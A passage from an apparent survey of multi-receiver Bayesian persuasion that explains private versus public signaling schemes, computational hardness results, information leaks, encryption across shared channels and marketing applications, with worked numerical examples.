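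Dughmi and Xu first show that, with two states, a sender with any monotone V wants to use every cap in full, so the scheme that does this is the best independent scheme. They then bound what he loses by not correlating the recommendations, using Shipra Agrawal and colleagues' result that the correlation gap of a monotone submodular function is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

The case where the sender needs only one adopter shows where the factor 1 − 1/e comes from. Let the persuasion levels a_1, …, a_n sum to A, with A at most 1. If the sender never recommends adoption to two receivers at once, he succeeds in the bad state with probability A. If he draws the recommendations independently, he fails with probability (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)…(1 − a_n), which is at most e^(−A). He therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−A), which is at least (1 − 1/e) × A. The bound 1 − e^(−A) is nearly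 exact when there are many receivers and all are hard to persuade. Independent draws succeed 65 percent of the time with ten receivers at a level of 0.1, and 63.4 percent of the time with 100 receivers at 0.01.

The sender usually gets more than 63 percent of the best total payoff, because he loses nothing in the good state. If the good state has probability p, the scheme earns at least 1 − (1 − p)/e of the best total payoff, which is about 75 percent when p is 1/3. The guarantee falls to 63 percent only as p approaches zero. Babichenko and Barman use the same limit to extend their hardness result from V⁺ to the sender's total payoff.

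The scheme doesn't depend on V, so a firm could use it before knowing how its customers overlap, as long as it was confident that returns diminish. Babichenko and Barman's method has to evaluate V for many sets. It offers no better guarantee, but it can fit the recommendations to a particular V, so it may do better in practice.

### Why the simple scheme fails with many states

With more than two states, the sender also has to choose the bad states in which to recommend adoption to each receiver, and the best choice depends on V. Dughmi and Xu show how badly a scheme that ignores V can do. There are n receivers and n² + 1 equally likely states. In one state every receiver gains 1 by adopting, and in each of the others she loses 1. The sender can therefore recommend adoption to each receiver in one bad state, or in several with probabilities that add up to 1. He earns 1 if any receiver adopts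 in one of n particular bad states, and nothing in any other state.

With n = 10, there are 100 bad states, 10 of them valuable. A sender who knows which ones are valuable can assign a different receiver to each and earn 1 in all ten. A sender whose scheme can't depend on V has to assign the receivers without this knowledge. If the valuable states are chosen at random, only a tenth of the assigned states are valuable on average, so the sender earns a tenth as much. For some choice of the valuable states, the sender must therefore earn at most a tenth as much. With m states in total, no scheme that ignores V can guarantee more than 1/⌊√(m − 1)⌋ of what a sender who knows V can earn.

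This example rules out schemes that ignore V, but the sender can still do well with independent signals. The bound on the correlation gap applies within each state, so the best independent scheme earns at least 63 percent of the optimum with any number of states. However, Dughmi and Xu prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of what the best independent scheme earns. Their proof again uses the division of goods. Each receiver is a good, each bad state is a bidder, and the sender chooses the bad state in which to use each receiver's trust.

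### Finding a scheme by sampling

For submodular objectives with many states, Dughmi and Xu instead look for a scheme that picks at random from a list of equally likely sets in each state. They prove that some scheme of this kind is fully persuasive and earns within ε of the optimum, on a scale where V is at most 1. The list for each state has

K = 108 n ln(2n m) / ε³

entries, where m is the number of states. This holds for every monotone objective, submodular or not.

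The idea is to draw K random sets from the optimal scheme in each state and use the sample in its place. The sample might by chance recommend a bad product to some receiver too often, and she would then stop obeying. Dughmi and Xu prevent this by changing the optimal scheme in two ways before sampling:

1. If a receiver who would lose by adopting hears "adopt" in some state with probability below ε/(3n), the sender always tells her to decline in that state. Rare recommendations are the hardest to reproduce in a sample. This costs the sender at most ε/3.
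2. He multiplies the remaining probabilities of bad advice by 3/(3 + ε), which gives every receiver a strict reason to obey. This also costs him at most ε/3.

With K draws per state, there is a positive probability that the sample keeps every receiver obedient and lowers the sender's payoff by at most another ε/3, so at least one suitable list exists.

With 100 receivers, ten states and ε = 0.1, K is about 82 million, far fewer than the 2^100 possible sets. An exactly optimal scheme needs at most 110 sets across all ten states, because the linear program has n + m constraints besides nonnegativity. The list of K sets is still useful because its entries all have the same probability, so the sender only has to decide which receivers belong in each entry.

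The sender can approximate the best private scheme by letting each entry contain a receiver with some probability between 0 and 1. Dughmi and Xu choose these probabilities with Calinescu and colleagues' method. In each state, the sender picks an entry at random and then draws each receiver's recommendation independently, using that entry's probabilities. The recommendations are still correlated because they all depend on the same entry. This scheme earns the sender at least (1 − 1/e) times the optimum, minus ε, and can be computed in time polynomial in n, m and 1/ε.

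### More than two actions

Castiglioni and colleagues extend the equivalence to receivers with any number of actions, such as voters who choose among several candidates. A set of adopters no longer fully describes the outcome, since the sender may also care what the others do. Instead of the best set, he has to find the list of actions, one per receiver, that maximizes his payoff plus a separate weight for each receiver's action. Under a mild condition on the family of objectives, he can compute the best private scheme in polynomial time exactly when he can solve this maximization problem in polynomial time.

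If the objective is anonymous, the sender can go through every count of how many receivers take each action. For each count, he assigns receivers to actions to maximize the total weight, a standard problem that can be solved quickly. But the number of counts rises quickly with the number of actions. With 100 receivers, there are 101 counts for two actions, 5,151 for three, about 4.6 million for five and more than four trillion for ten.

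Castiglioni and colleagues describe the problem as *fixed-parameter tractable* in the number of actions, which usually means that the power of n in the running time does not depend on that number. In their proof, the power rises with every extra action, so the method is fast only when there are few actions.

### Hierarchies of receivers

All these methods rely on each receiver seeing only her own signal. Zabarnyi studies a hierarchy with two states, where each receiver has at most one direct superior and also sees the signals of everyone below her. The best scheme is still computable in polynomial time for additive and anonymous objectives, though for anonymous ones it may use so many signals that the algorithm can only give a compact description of it. For supermodular objectives, the best scheme has a simple formula when signals are private, but computing it in a hierarchy is NP-hard.

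The nested scheme fails if a manager is easier to persuade than someone below her, for the same reason that it fails in public. When she is told to adopt and her subordinate is told to decline, she realizes that the product is bad. If every manager is at least as hard to persuade as the people below her, the nested scheme is still optimal.

Zabarnyi's hard cases use separate chains of three receivers in which the middle one is the easiest to persuade. In these cases, finding the best scheme also solves *max-cut*, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within ε of the optimum for every ε > 0 in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

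A simple scheme does guarantee a share of 1/(h + 1), where h is the largest number of superiors above any receiver, so the share is at least one third for a chain of three. In the bad state, the sender uses the nested scheme with probability 1/(h + 1) and otherwise tells everyone to decline. In the good state, he sometimes sends the mixed recommendations that would otherwise reveal a bad product. A manager who is told to adopt while her subordinate is told to decline therefore cannot be sure that the product is bad, and the sender uses these combinations often enough in the good state that she still obeys.

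Computing the best scheme becomes hard, even for anonymous objectives, when two managers who can't see each other's signals share a subordinate. Zabarnyi proves this for hierarchies with only two levels and a sender's payoff that takes only three values.

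## Public signals and leaked signals

The schemes so far require that each receiver see only her own signal, which many senders can't arrange. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* gives three reasons to study public signals instead: private channels can cost too much when there are many receivers, receivers may share what they hear, and telling people different things can seem unfair. A public signal avoids these problems but gives every receiver the same posterior, which usually lowers the sender's payoff.

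### The cost of a shared belief

Take again the 30 products, 10 good and 20 bad, and the three buyers with persuasion levels of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A public scheme puts some of the products in a recommended group that everyone can see. If the group contains all 10 good products, receiver 1 buys from it as long as it has at most 16 bad ones. Receiver 2 accepts at most 10, and receiver 3 at most 4. The sender has to pick one mixture for everybody:

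| Bad products in the group | Size of the group | Who adopts | Total adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 | Receiver 1 | 26 |
| 10 | 20 | Receivers 1 and 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 14 | All three | 42 |

The best group has four bad products and leads to 42 adoptions, or 1.4 per product. Splitting the good products among several groups wouldn't help, because no group leads to more than 4.2 adoptions per good product. With private recommendations, the sender can give each buyer her own group, which leads to 2.0 adoptions per product.

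The same reasoning covers any monotone objective V when there are two states and nobody would adopt on the prior alone. Number the receivers from the easiest to persuade to the hardest, and set V to 0 when nobody adopts. To persuade the first j receivers, the sender announces "adopt" in every good case and in a share a_j of the bad ones. His best public payoff is the largest of the values

[p + (1 − p) a_j] × V({1, …, j}), for j = 1, …, n

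In the three-receiver example, this gives the following payoffs, averaged over both states:

| Sender's objective | Best private scheme | Best public scheme | Who adopts after the public "adopt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adopters | 2.0 | 1.4 | All three |
| Profit, production cost 0.5 × √k | 1.35 | 1.00 | All three |
| √k from k adopters | 1.38 | 0.94 | Receivers 1 and 2 |
| At least one adopter | 1 | 0.867 | Receiver 1 |
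| At least two adopters | 0.8 | 0.667 | Receivers 1 and 2 |
| All three adopt | 0.467 | 0.467 | All three |

For some of these objectives, the sender gives up on persuading the most skeptical receivers even when the product is good, which he never has to do with private signals.

The last row is the same for both kinds of scheme because the sender succeeds only when receiver 3 adopts. She accepts at most 4 of the 20 bad products, however the sender communicates with her, and an announcement that convinces her also convinces the other two. This case meets Arieli and Babichenko's conditions for a public scheme to be optimal.

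A sender who needs only one adopter loses fairly little here, but Dughmi and Xu show that he can lose almost everything. In their example, n identical receivers each gain 1 by adopting in the good state and lose 1 by adopting in the bad one. The good state has probability 1/(n + 1), so every persuasion level is 1/n. With private signals, the sender picks one receiver at random in the bad state and recommends adoption only to her. Somebody then always adopts. With a public signal, identical receivers all do the same thing, so the sender succeeds with probability at most

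1/(n + 1) + n/(n + 1) × 1/n = 2/(n + 1)

This is about 18 percent with ten receivers and 2 percent with 99.

Each receiver in this example adopts with probability 2/(n + 1) under either scheme, so the whole loss comes from the sender being unable to choose who adopts together. In the three-receiver example, the sender who counts adopters doesn't care who adopts together. He loses because receivers 1 and 2 adopt less often than they would with private signals.

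### Why public schemes are hard to compute

With two states, the sender can find the best public signal by comparing n payoffs. Dughmi and Xu prove that with many states it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed share of the best public payoff, even when the sender's payoff is simply the number of adopters. With private signals, this sender's problem is easy because it splits into a separate problem for each receiver.

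The two versions differ only in their constraints. With private signals, a receiver's gains and losses have to balance across all the cases in which she hears "adopt". With public signals, she also knows what the sender recommends to everyone else, so her gains and losses have to balance separately for each set of adopters that includes her. For 20 receivers, there are more than ten million constraints instead of 20.

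Dughmi and Xu's proof turns a network of n linked points into a persuasion problem. Each point is both a receiver and a possible state, and all states are equally likely. A receiver gains 1/2 by adopting if the state is her own point. She loses 1 if the state is a point linked to hers, and 1/(4n) if it is any other point.

Two linked receivers i and j never both adopt after the same public signal. Let x_i and x_j be the posterior probabilities of their points. Receiver i adopts only if x_i/2 is at least x_j, and receiver j only if x_j/2 is at least x_i. Both conditions can hold only if x_i and x_j are zero, but then neither receiver has anything to gain, and both decline. The adopters therefore form an *independent set*, a set of points with no links between them.

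The sender would like to divide the network into a few large independent sets and announce which of them contains the state. This amounts to coloring the points so that no two linked points have the same color. If he announces the color of the state, every receiver with that color adopts, because her own point is as likely as any other of that color and her possible gain of 1/2 outweighs the losses on the other points, which add up to less than 1/4.

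Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish two types of network. In the first, q colors are enough for nearly all the points, with about equally many points of each color. In the second, every independent set contains less than 1/q^(k+1) of the points. This holds for any positive whole number k and any whole number q of at least 2^k + 1. The sender can persuade about 1/q of the receivers in the first type but less than 1/q^(k+1) in the second. The first share is at least about q^k times the second, which can be as large a ratio as we like. A fast method that guaranteed some fixed share of the best payoff would therefore distinguish the two types.

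With private signals, the sender could tell each receiver to adopt whenever the state is her own point or any point not linked to hers. If each point had only a few links, nearly everyone would adopt in nearly every state.

### Cases with faster methods

*On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* gives a fast method for finding the sender's best public signal when the number of states is fixed. With three states, each possible belief is a point in a triangle. For each receiver, a straight line across the triangle separates the beliefs at which she adopts from those at which she declines. With 100 receivers, these lines cut the triangle into at most 5,051 regions, and no receiver's action changes within a region. The sender therefore needs to consider at most 5,051 sets of adopters instead of 2^100. He finds the regions by adding one line at a time, then solves a linear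 program that includes only those sets.

With d states, the number of regions grows at most like n^d, so the method is practical only when d is small. It works for any objective, even one that is hard to maximize directly, but it requires that not too many receivers be indifferent at the same belief. Suppose two states are equally likely and every receiver gains 1 by adopting in one state and loses 1 in the other. Without any information, all of them are indifferent, and because ties are broken in the sender's favor, he can choose any set of adopters. Finding his best scheme is then as hard as finding the set that maximizes V. This is easy if V is monotone, because he chooses everyone, but it may be hard otherwise. Small random differences in payoffs remove the problem.

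Whether public or private schemes are easier to compute depends on the objective and the number of states. With an additive objective and many states, private schemes are easy to compute and public ones are hard. With a submodular objective and two states, public schemes are easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm for private schemes can guarantee more than about 63 percent of the optimum unless P = NP.

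Suppose receivers tolerate small losses, following a recommendation as long as the other action is better by at most a small amount ε. If the sender's objective is monotone, submodular and the same in every state, the sender can get at least 1 − ε times the best payoff from a public signal. For any fixed ε, computing such a signal takes polynomial time even with many states.

The method adapts a technique by Yu Cheng and colleagues. It replaces each posterior with a coarser one, made by drawing a limited number of states from the posterior and using their frequencies as the new probabilities. Most receivers' expected payoffs barely change, but each intended adopter has a small chance, at most ε, of no longer being willing to adopt. The sender has to know how much these dropouts could lower his payoff, since many receivers might drop out at once.

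The nested lotteries that are best for supermodular objectives are the worst for submodular ones, so they give a lower bound on the sender's payoff in the submodular case. If the lottery is nested and each member of a group stays with probability at least 1 − ε, the whole group stays with probability at least 1 − ε. A sender with a submodular objective therefore loses at most a share ε of the payoff. A sender who needs all n members of a group could lose as much as nε, because a different receiver might drop out each time.

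The tolerance ε can't shrink too quickly as the number of receivers n grows. If ε is 1/(4n), guaranteeing any fixed share of the best payoff is again NP-hard, even when the sender's payoff is just the number of adopters.

**General objectives.** For other objectives, including the thresholds common in voting, this tolerance doesn't allow a polynomial-time method. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* proves that the sender needs roughly n^(log n) steps to guarantee any share of the optimum, where n is the size of the problem. The proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time.

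The paper also has a method that takes about this long and works for any monotone objective that doesn't depend on the state. It again uses coarse posteriors, but with enough draws that no receiver's expected payoff changes by more than ε. The number of draws grows with (log n)/ε². With 100 receivers and an ε of 0.1, the sender needs several hundred draws for each posterior and has to consider every coarse posterior they could produce, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest.

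**Receivers who decide in advance.** *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* also considers receivers who either follow every recommendation or ignore them all and act on the prior, roughly like a person deciding whether to let software choose for her. Each receiver's gains and losses have to balance only on average, as they do with private signals. In the three-receiver example, the sender again gets 2.0 adopters per product, even though everybody can see every recommendation. But receiver 1 would have to adopt some products that she could tell were bad from receiver 3's recommendation. This seems plausible only if she doesn't look at it or can't overrule the software.

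### Shared channels and encryption

Many senders can do something between making one public announcement and sending a private message to each person. For instance, a politician may speak through several newspapers, each with its own readers. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* studies senders with any number of channels, each of which reaches some of the receivers.

One receiver *information-dominates* another if she sees every channel that the other sees. One arrangement of channels is at least as good for the sender as a second, whatever the prior and the payoffs, if and only if every receiver who information-dominates another in the first arrangement also dominates that same receiver in the second. Simone Galperti and Jacopo Perego earlier reached a similar result for information that spreads through a network.

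It follows that if no receiver dominates another, the sender can do as well as with fully private channels. Suppose there are three channels. Receiver 1 sees channels A and B, receiver 2 sees B and C, and receiver 3 sees C and A. No channel is private, but the sender can still send receiver 1 a secret recommendation:

1. He writes "adopt" as 1 and "decline" as 0.
2. He tosses a coin to get a key, which is also 0 or 1.
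3. He sends the key on channel B.
4. On channel A, he sends the recommendation if the key is 0 and its opposite if the key is 1.

Receiver 1 sees both channels, so she can use the key to decode the message and learn her recommendation. Receiver 2 sees only the key, and receiver 3 sees only the coded message, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the recommendation. The sender can send the other two receivers their recommendations in the same way, using new keys.

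This approach needs few channels. If each receiver sees a different half of the channels, nobody sees every channel that someone else sees, so four channels are enough for six receivers and ten are enough for 252. The same idea applies to social networks in which people see their neighbors' signals. If more than three people form a circle and each also sees her two neighbors' signals, nobody sees everything that someone else sees, so the sender can do as well as if the signals were private.

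Finding the best scheme can be harder with shared channels than when all signals are public or all are private. Suppose there are two states, and the sender divides the receivers into groups and earns a reward for each group in which enough people adopt. The best scheme is easy to compute in the public and private cases, but *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* proves that computing it is NP-hard in general. In the hard cases, the sender must inform a given number of people who each watch one channel, while informing as few as possible of those who watch several. To do this, he has to find the channels whose audiences overlap the most.

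Encryption also depends on the sender knowing who sees which signals. If receivers 2 and 3 share their signals, they have both the key and the coded message, so they can read receiver 1's recommendation.

### When one recommendation leaks

Haghtalab and colleagues study leaks that the sender can't foresee, such as a customer posting a personalized advertisement on social media. Even one leak can hurt the sender badly, because the best private schemes recommend declining only in the bad state, so a leaked recommendation to decline reveals that the state is bad.

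In the three-receiver example, suppose the sender uses the nested scheme and receiver 3 posts her recommendation publicly. She hears "decline" for 80 percent of bad products, and receivers 1 and 2 then decline as well. The average number of adopters per product falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the same as with the best public scheme. If receiver 2 leaks her recommendation instead, the average falls to 1.8. A leak from receiver 1 does not change the average, because she hears "decline" only when everyone else does.

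The damage is greater in Haghtalab and colleagues' example, where the persuasion levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.001 and the nested scheme earns the seller about 0.9 on a bad product. The third buyer hears "do not buy" for 99.9 percent of bad products. If she reveals this, nobody buys those products, and the seller's average earnings on a bad product fall to 0.001 × 2.13, or about 0.002.

To prevent this, he can sometimes say "do not buy" when the product is good, tossing a separate fair coin for each buyer to decide what to recommend. When the product is bad, he uses each set of buyers from the nested scheme with a quarter of its old probability, and otherwise tells everyone not to buy.

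A leaked "do not buy" is then no longer proof of a bad product. Suppose buyer 2 hears "buy" and learns that buyer 3 heard "do not buy". This happens with probability 1/4 if the product is good and 0.499/4 if it is bad. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.499, below her persuasion level of 0.5, so she still buys. The seller keeps a quarter of his earlier profit on bad products, about 0.22.

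That figure leaves out the good products. The seller now recommends each of them to only half of the buyers on average, so his profit on a good product falls from 2.13 to 0.94. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that he can keep the full 2.13 by disclosing the state, but he then earns nothing on bad products. With these numbers, the coin tosses are better than full disclosure only if fewer than about 16 percent of products are good.

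The seller earns more in both states with a simple public scheme than with the coin tosses. He always tells buyer 3 not to buy, and he tells buyers 1 and 2 to buy every good product and half of the bad ones. He earns 1.29 on a good product and 0.65 on a bad one. Leaks make no difference, because buyers 1 and 2 always get the same recommendation and buyer 3's never changes. The coin tosses are therefore not the best response to a leak in this example, but they come with a guarantee for any objective and any persuasion levels.

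### The price of guarding against k leaks

Haghtalab and colleagues call a scheme *k-worst-case persuasive* if every receiver who hears "adopt" still wants to adopt after seeing any k other receivers' signals. Receivers who hear "decline" are allowed to change their minds, since extra adopters never hurt a sender with a monotone objective. If they also had to keep following their recommendations, only public schemes would qualify when k is at least 2 and all persuasion levels differ.

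The loss from this protection is measured by the best private payoff divided by the best payoff from a scheme that can withstand k leaks. Haghtalab and colleagues bound this ratio using *subsampling*, which generalizes the coin tosses. In the good state, the sender recommends adoption to each receiver independently with probability 1/2. A receiver who hears "adopt" and sees k leaked signals has seen k + 1 signals, and each possible combination of them has probability 1/2^(k+1) in the good state. In the bad state, the sender multiplies the old probability of each nonempty set by 1/2^(k+1). Receiver i then hears "adopt" in the bad state with probability at most a_i/2^(k+1), so no combination of leaks can make her unwilling to adopt.

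The sender keeps 1/2^(k+1) of his private payoff in the bad state. If most of his private payoff comes from the good state, he discloses the state instead. The better of the two schemes gives him at least 1/2^(k+2) of the private optimum, so the ratio of the private optimum to his payoff is at most of order 2^k.

A sender with submodular utility can do much better, because his utility stays reasonably high when some adopters drop out. In the good state, he recommends adoption to each receiver with a lower probability γ. In the bad state, with probability (1 − γ)^k, he draws a set from the original scheme and keeps each member with probability γ. Otherwise, he tells everyone to decline. The factor γ reduces "adopt" signals by the same proportion in both states, so a leaked "adopt" does no harm. The factor (1 − γ)^k protects against up to k leaked "decline" signals.

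If γ is about 1/k, this factor is roughly 1/e. A randomly chosen share γ of the adopters is worth at least γ times as much as all of them, so the private payoff exceeds the guarantee by a factor of order k. With ten leaks, the guarantee is about 3.5 percent of the private payoff in the bad state, compared with 0.05 percent under fair coin tosses.

For supermodular objectives, the price also has an upper bound of order n, because leaks do not affect a public scheme. The nested scheme earns a_1 w_1 + … + a_n w_n in the bad state, where w_j is again what receiver j adds to those before her. If the sender uses the public scheme that persuades the first j receivers, he earns a_j × V({1, …, j}) in the bad state, which is at least a_j w_j. Choosing the j with the largest a_j w_j therefore gives him at least 1/n of what the nested scheme earns there.

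Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a supermodular sender can't generally do better than these two limits, so his price is of order min(2^k, n). In their hard example, the good state is so rare that it hardly matters. Receiver j has persuasion level 1/2^j and adds 2^j to the sender's payoff, but only if every receiver before her also adopts. Every term a_j w_j is therefore exactly 1, and the nested scheme earns n in the bad state.

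Suppose the signals are public. If the hardest receiver to persuade in a set is number j, the sender can announce that set in the bad state at most 1/2^j times as often as in the good state. The set is worth less than 2^(j+1) to him, so it earns him less than twice its probability in the good state. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so he earns less than 2 in total, however many receivers there are. With k leaks, a similar argument applies to groups of sets that a receiver can't tell apart. In a group of 1,000 receivers, roughly ten leaked signals per receiver can make private signals worth little more to the sender than public ones, because 2^10 is about 1,000.

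### Random leaks and masking

These prices apply to the most harmful leaks possible. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider random leaks, and let the sender accept that some receivers will ignore his recommendations.

Suppose one of the three buyers, chosen at random, announces her signal to the others. The original nested scheme still earns the seller about 0.52 on a bad product. A leak from buyer 1 does no harm, and a leak from buyer 2 loses the seller only the sales he would have made to buyer 1 alone. Buyer 3's leaks cause almost all of the remaining damage. The seller can avoid it by *masking* her signal, which means always telling her not to buy. He then tells buyers 1 and 2 to buy every good product. He recommends a bad product to both of them half the time and to buyer 1 alone the other half. His average profit on a bad product rises to about 0.81, close to the 0.9 he would earn without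 leaks, but he no longer sells good products to buyer 3.

For a supermodular sender with many receivers, the same idea works when k random receivers broadcast their signals. The sender ranks the receivers from easiest to hardest to persuade and picks a block of about n/k consecutive receivers. Everyone after the block always hears "decline", so their signals contain no information. Everyone before the block hears "adopt" whenever anyone in it does, so the scheme works as long as nobody in the block leaks, which is reasonably likely. There are about k such blocks, and at least one accounts for a share of order 1/k of the nested scheme's payoff in the bad state.

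The table shows how the price depends on who sees the leaks:

| Leaked signals | Supermodular objective | Submodular objective |
|---|---|---|
| Any k signals per receiver, worst case | min(2^k, n) | k |
| k random receivers leak to one other person | Constant | Constant |
| k random receivers share with one another | About k | Constant |
| k random receivers broadcast to everyone | k | At most k |
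| Each receiver sees k random signals | At most min(2^k, n) | At most k |

All entries omit constant factors. The lower bounds for supermodular objectives in the third and fourth rows apply only to schemes whose recommendations are nested in both states, so other schemes might do better. The constant for submodular objectives in the third row assumes that a fixed fraction of the receivers takes no part in the sharing.

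Finding the exact best scheme appears to be much harder for random leaks than for worst-case leaks, which still lead to a linear program. A small change in a recommendation can make a receiver stop adopting after one leak but not after another, so the sender's payoff can jump. The obvious method has to consider every combination of responses, and the number of combinations is doubly exponential in n.

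Toygar Kerman and Anastas Tenev found that the sender may also gain by using signals that aren't plain recommendations, and that extra leaks can even help him. In the three-channel example, each of three receivers has her own channel, and receiver 1's signal leaks to receiver 2. Receiver 2 then sees everything that receiver 1 sees, which can lower the sender's payoff. But if receiver 2's signal also leaks to receiver 3, and receiver 3's to receiver 1, each receiver sees two of the three channels and none sees everything that another sees. A sender who knows about the leaks can then encrypt his recommendations and get as high a payoff as if nothing had leaked.

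## Marketing to buyers whose tastes may be unknown

A seller who sends personalized advertisements fits the model fairly closely. He knows whether his product is good, and each potential buyer must decide whether to buy it without knowing this. The advertisements are his signals, and his signaling scheme is the rule for which advertisement each buyer gets when the product is good and when it is bad. *Inflated Recommendations* (2025) likewise treats a firm that commits to a recommendation policy as a case of Bayesian persuasion.

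Babichenko and Barman justify the seller's commitment by repeated dealings, in which buyers may notice if he departs from his rule. This justification works well here because a regular customer can check how many of the products recommended to her were bad. She can't check which other customers got the same recommendation, but she has no reason to care. The seller's concern for his reputation therefore only has to keep him within the cap for each buyer, and he can freely choose how recommendations are correlated across buyers.

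### Opinion leaders

Viral marketing relies on a few early adopters to spread a product by word of mouth. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2015), David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos study which people a marketer should start with, given a network and a rule for how influence spreads through it. They assume that all of these *opinion leaders* adopt the product, for example after receiving free samples. Babichenko and Barman study the complementary problem of persuading the leaders when some are harder to convince than others.

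In this version, V(S) is the average number of people who end up with the product if exactly the leaders in S adopt first. This objective is often submodular. Suppose, for example, that each new adopter has one chance to convince each friend and succeeds with a fixed probability. We can toss a coin for every friendship in advance and keep only the links where the attempt would succeed. The product then reaches everyone connected to a leader in S by a chain of these links. An extra leader adds only the people whom the leaders in S don't already reach, so she never adds more people when S is larger. This holds for every outcome of the coin tosses, so it also holds on average.

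Take two leaders who each have a persuasion level of 0.5. Each reaches 100 people alone, but together they reach only 160, because 40 people follow both. In the bad state, the seller could toss a coin to choose which leader gets the recommendation (alternating), toss a separate coin for each leader (independent), or toss one coin for both (joint):

| In the bad state | Both adopt | One adopts | Neither adopts | Average reach |
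|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90 |
| Joint | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 80 |

A good product reaches 160 people under all three schemes. If a third of products are good, the schemes reach an average of 120, 113 and 107 people, compared with 53 if the seller discloses the quality.

These figures assume that followers copy a leader without thinking about why the other declined. Suppose instead that followers have the same payoffs as the leaders, know the scheme, and see what every leader they follow has done. Both leaders always adopt a good product, so the 40 people who follow both conclude that a product is bad if only one leader adopts it. A leader who adopts alone therefore reaches only 60 people. In the bad state, alternating recommendations reach 60 people on average, independent ones 70 and joint ones 80, which reverses the ranking.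 The leaders' visible choices have the same effect as leaked advertisements. Spreading out the recommendations therefore works best when followers pay little attention to leaders who decline.

### Limited stock

The model also requires that buyers not affect one another's payoffs. Network effects violate this assumption, and so does limited stock, even if each buyer uses the product alone.

Suppose a seller has one unit and two potential buyers, and earns 1 if he sells it. The product is good with probability 1/3. Each buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so each has a persuasion level of 0.5. According to the model, the seller can always make a sale by telling both buyers to order when the product is good and telling only one, chosen by a coin toss, to order when it is bad. But when both order, each gets the unit only half the time. A buyer who obeys therefore gets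 a good product with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and a bad one with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so she expects to lose.

No other scheme avoids this problem. Only one buyer can get the unit, so the buyers' combined expected gain from good products is at most 1/3, and this gain has to cover their losses from bad ones. The seller can therefore sell a bad product at most half the time, and his chance of making a sale falls from 1 to 2/3.

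Shoppers may also draw conclusions from stock levels. According to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), Cui and colleagues (2019) randomly varied inventory information on Amazon to study how consumers learn from it. If shoppers take low stock as a sign of quality, each sale influences later buyers.

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, tested private recommendations about scarce options in an online experiment with 2,600 participants. Participants in groups of four chose between two options with two places each. They knew their payoff from one option, but only the possible payoffs from the other. In one treatment, a computer privately recommended an option to each person, with the announced aim of maximizing the group's total payoff.

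About 71.5 percent of participants chose the recommended option. Even when a person's interest matched the group's, fewer people followed the recommendation than theory predicted, and the recommendations did no better for the group than telling everyone their exact payoffs. When the two interests conflicted, 38 percent followed a recommendation that was bad for them, largely because they misunderstood the game. The recommendations came from a computer with no product to sell, so people might well trust a real seller less.

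### Misjudging a buyer

Even with unlimited stock, the seller has to know every buyer's persuasion level. In *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2021) call it "unreasonable in practice" to assume that the sender knows receivers' payoffs.

A mistake about a buyer's tastes can lose the seller that buyer entirely, because the best schemes leave buyers indifferent. In the three-receiver example, suppose receiver 2's level is 0.45, but the seller thinks it is 0.5. If he knew the truth, he could get her to buy with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.633. Because he thinks it is 0.5, he recommends half of the bad products to her. After "adopt", her posterior that the product is good is 0.5, but she needs about 0.526, so she never buys.

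The opposite mistake, treating a buyer of level 0.5 as if her level were 0.45, does much less harm. It lowers her probability of buying from 0.667 to 0.633. A seller choosing between the two levels should use 0.45 unless he is more than 95 percent sure that the buyer's level is 0.5.

How much the seller loses depends on how uncertain he is about the buyer's level. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, he should treat it as 0.4, and she buys with probability 0.6. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, he does best to recommend a quarter of the bad products. She follows his recommendation if her level is at least 0.25, so she buys with probability 0.75 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25) = 0.375. The probability would be 0.333 under full disclosure and would average 0.667 if he knew her level. He therefore loses seven-eighths of what he could gain from persuasion if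 he knew her level.

### Safety margins

With two states, a seller who knows the levels approximately can protect his whole scheme the same way he avoids ties, by sometimes recommending a bad product to nobody. If his estimates are at most 10 percent too high, recommending a bad product to nobody with probability 0.1 keeps any number of buyers obedient. He still gets at least 90 percent of the payoff he expected in the bad state and all of it in the good state.

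Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study a sender who knows each of a single receiver's payoffs only to within a small interval, with any finite number of states and actions. The sender maximizes his worst-case payoff or minimizes his largest possible regret, which is the difference between his payoff and what he could have got had he known the receiver's payoffs. In all but exceptional cases, his payoff approaches the full-knowledge payoff as the intervals shrink. The proof moves each posterior slightly, to a belief at which the intended action is best for the receiver for any payoffs in the intervals.

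The exceptions arise when the sender relies on an action that the receiver is willing to take only because it exactly ties with another. In one example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. She gets 1 from a long contract, 0.1 from a short one and 0 from a rejection. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate, full disclosure gets her a long contract half the time. If he prefers the short contract even slightly, he never offers the long one, and her expected payoff falls from 0.5 to less than 0.1.

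This can't happen when the buyer strictly gains from a good product and strictly loses from a bad one, because the seller can always make his recommendation a little more reliable. But the theorem concerns errors that shrink to zero, so a seller can't use it to work out how much he will lose if his estimates are off by a third.

### Learning from repeated sales

A seller who makes many sales can also learn about his customers. In Castiglioni and colleagues' model, each of several receivers has a *type*, which determines her payoffs. In every round, the seller chooses a private scheme without knowing the receivers' types and learns them afterward. The types can follow any sequence fixed in advance, including the worst one for him.

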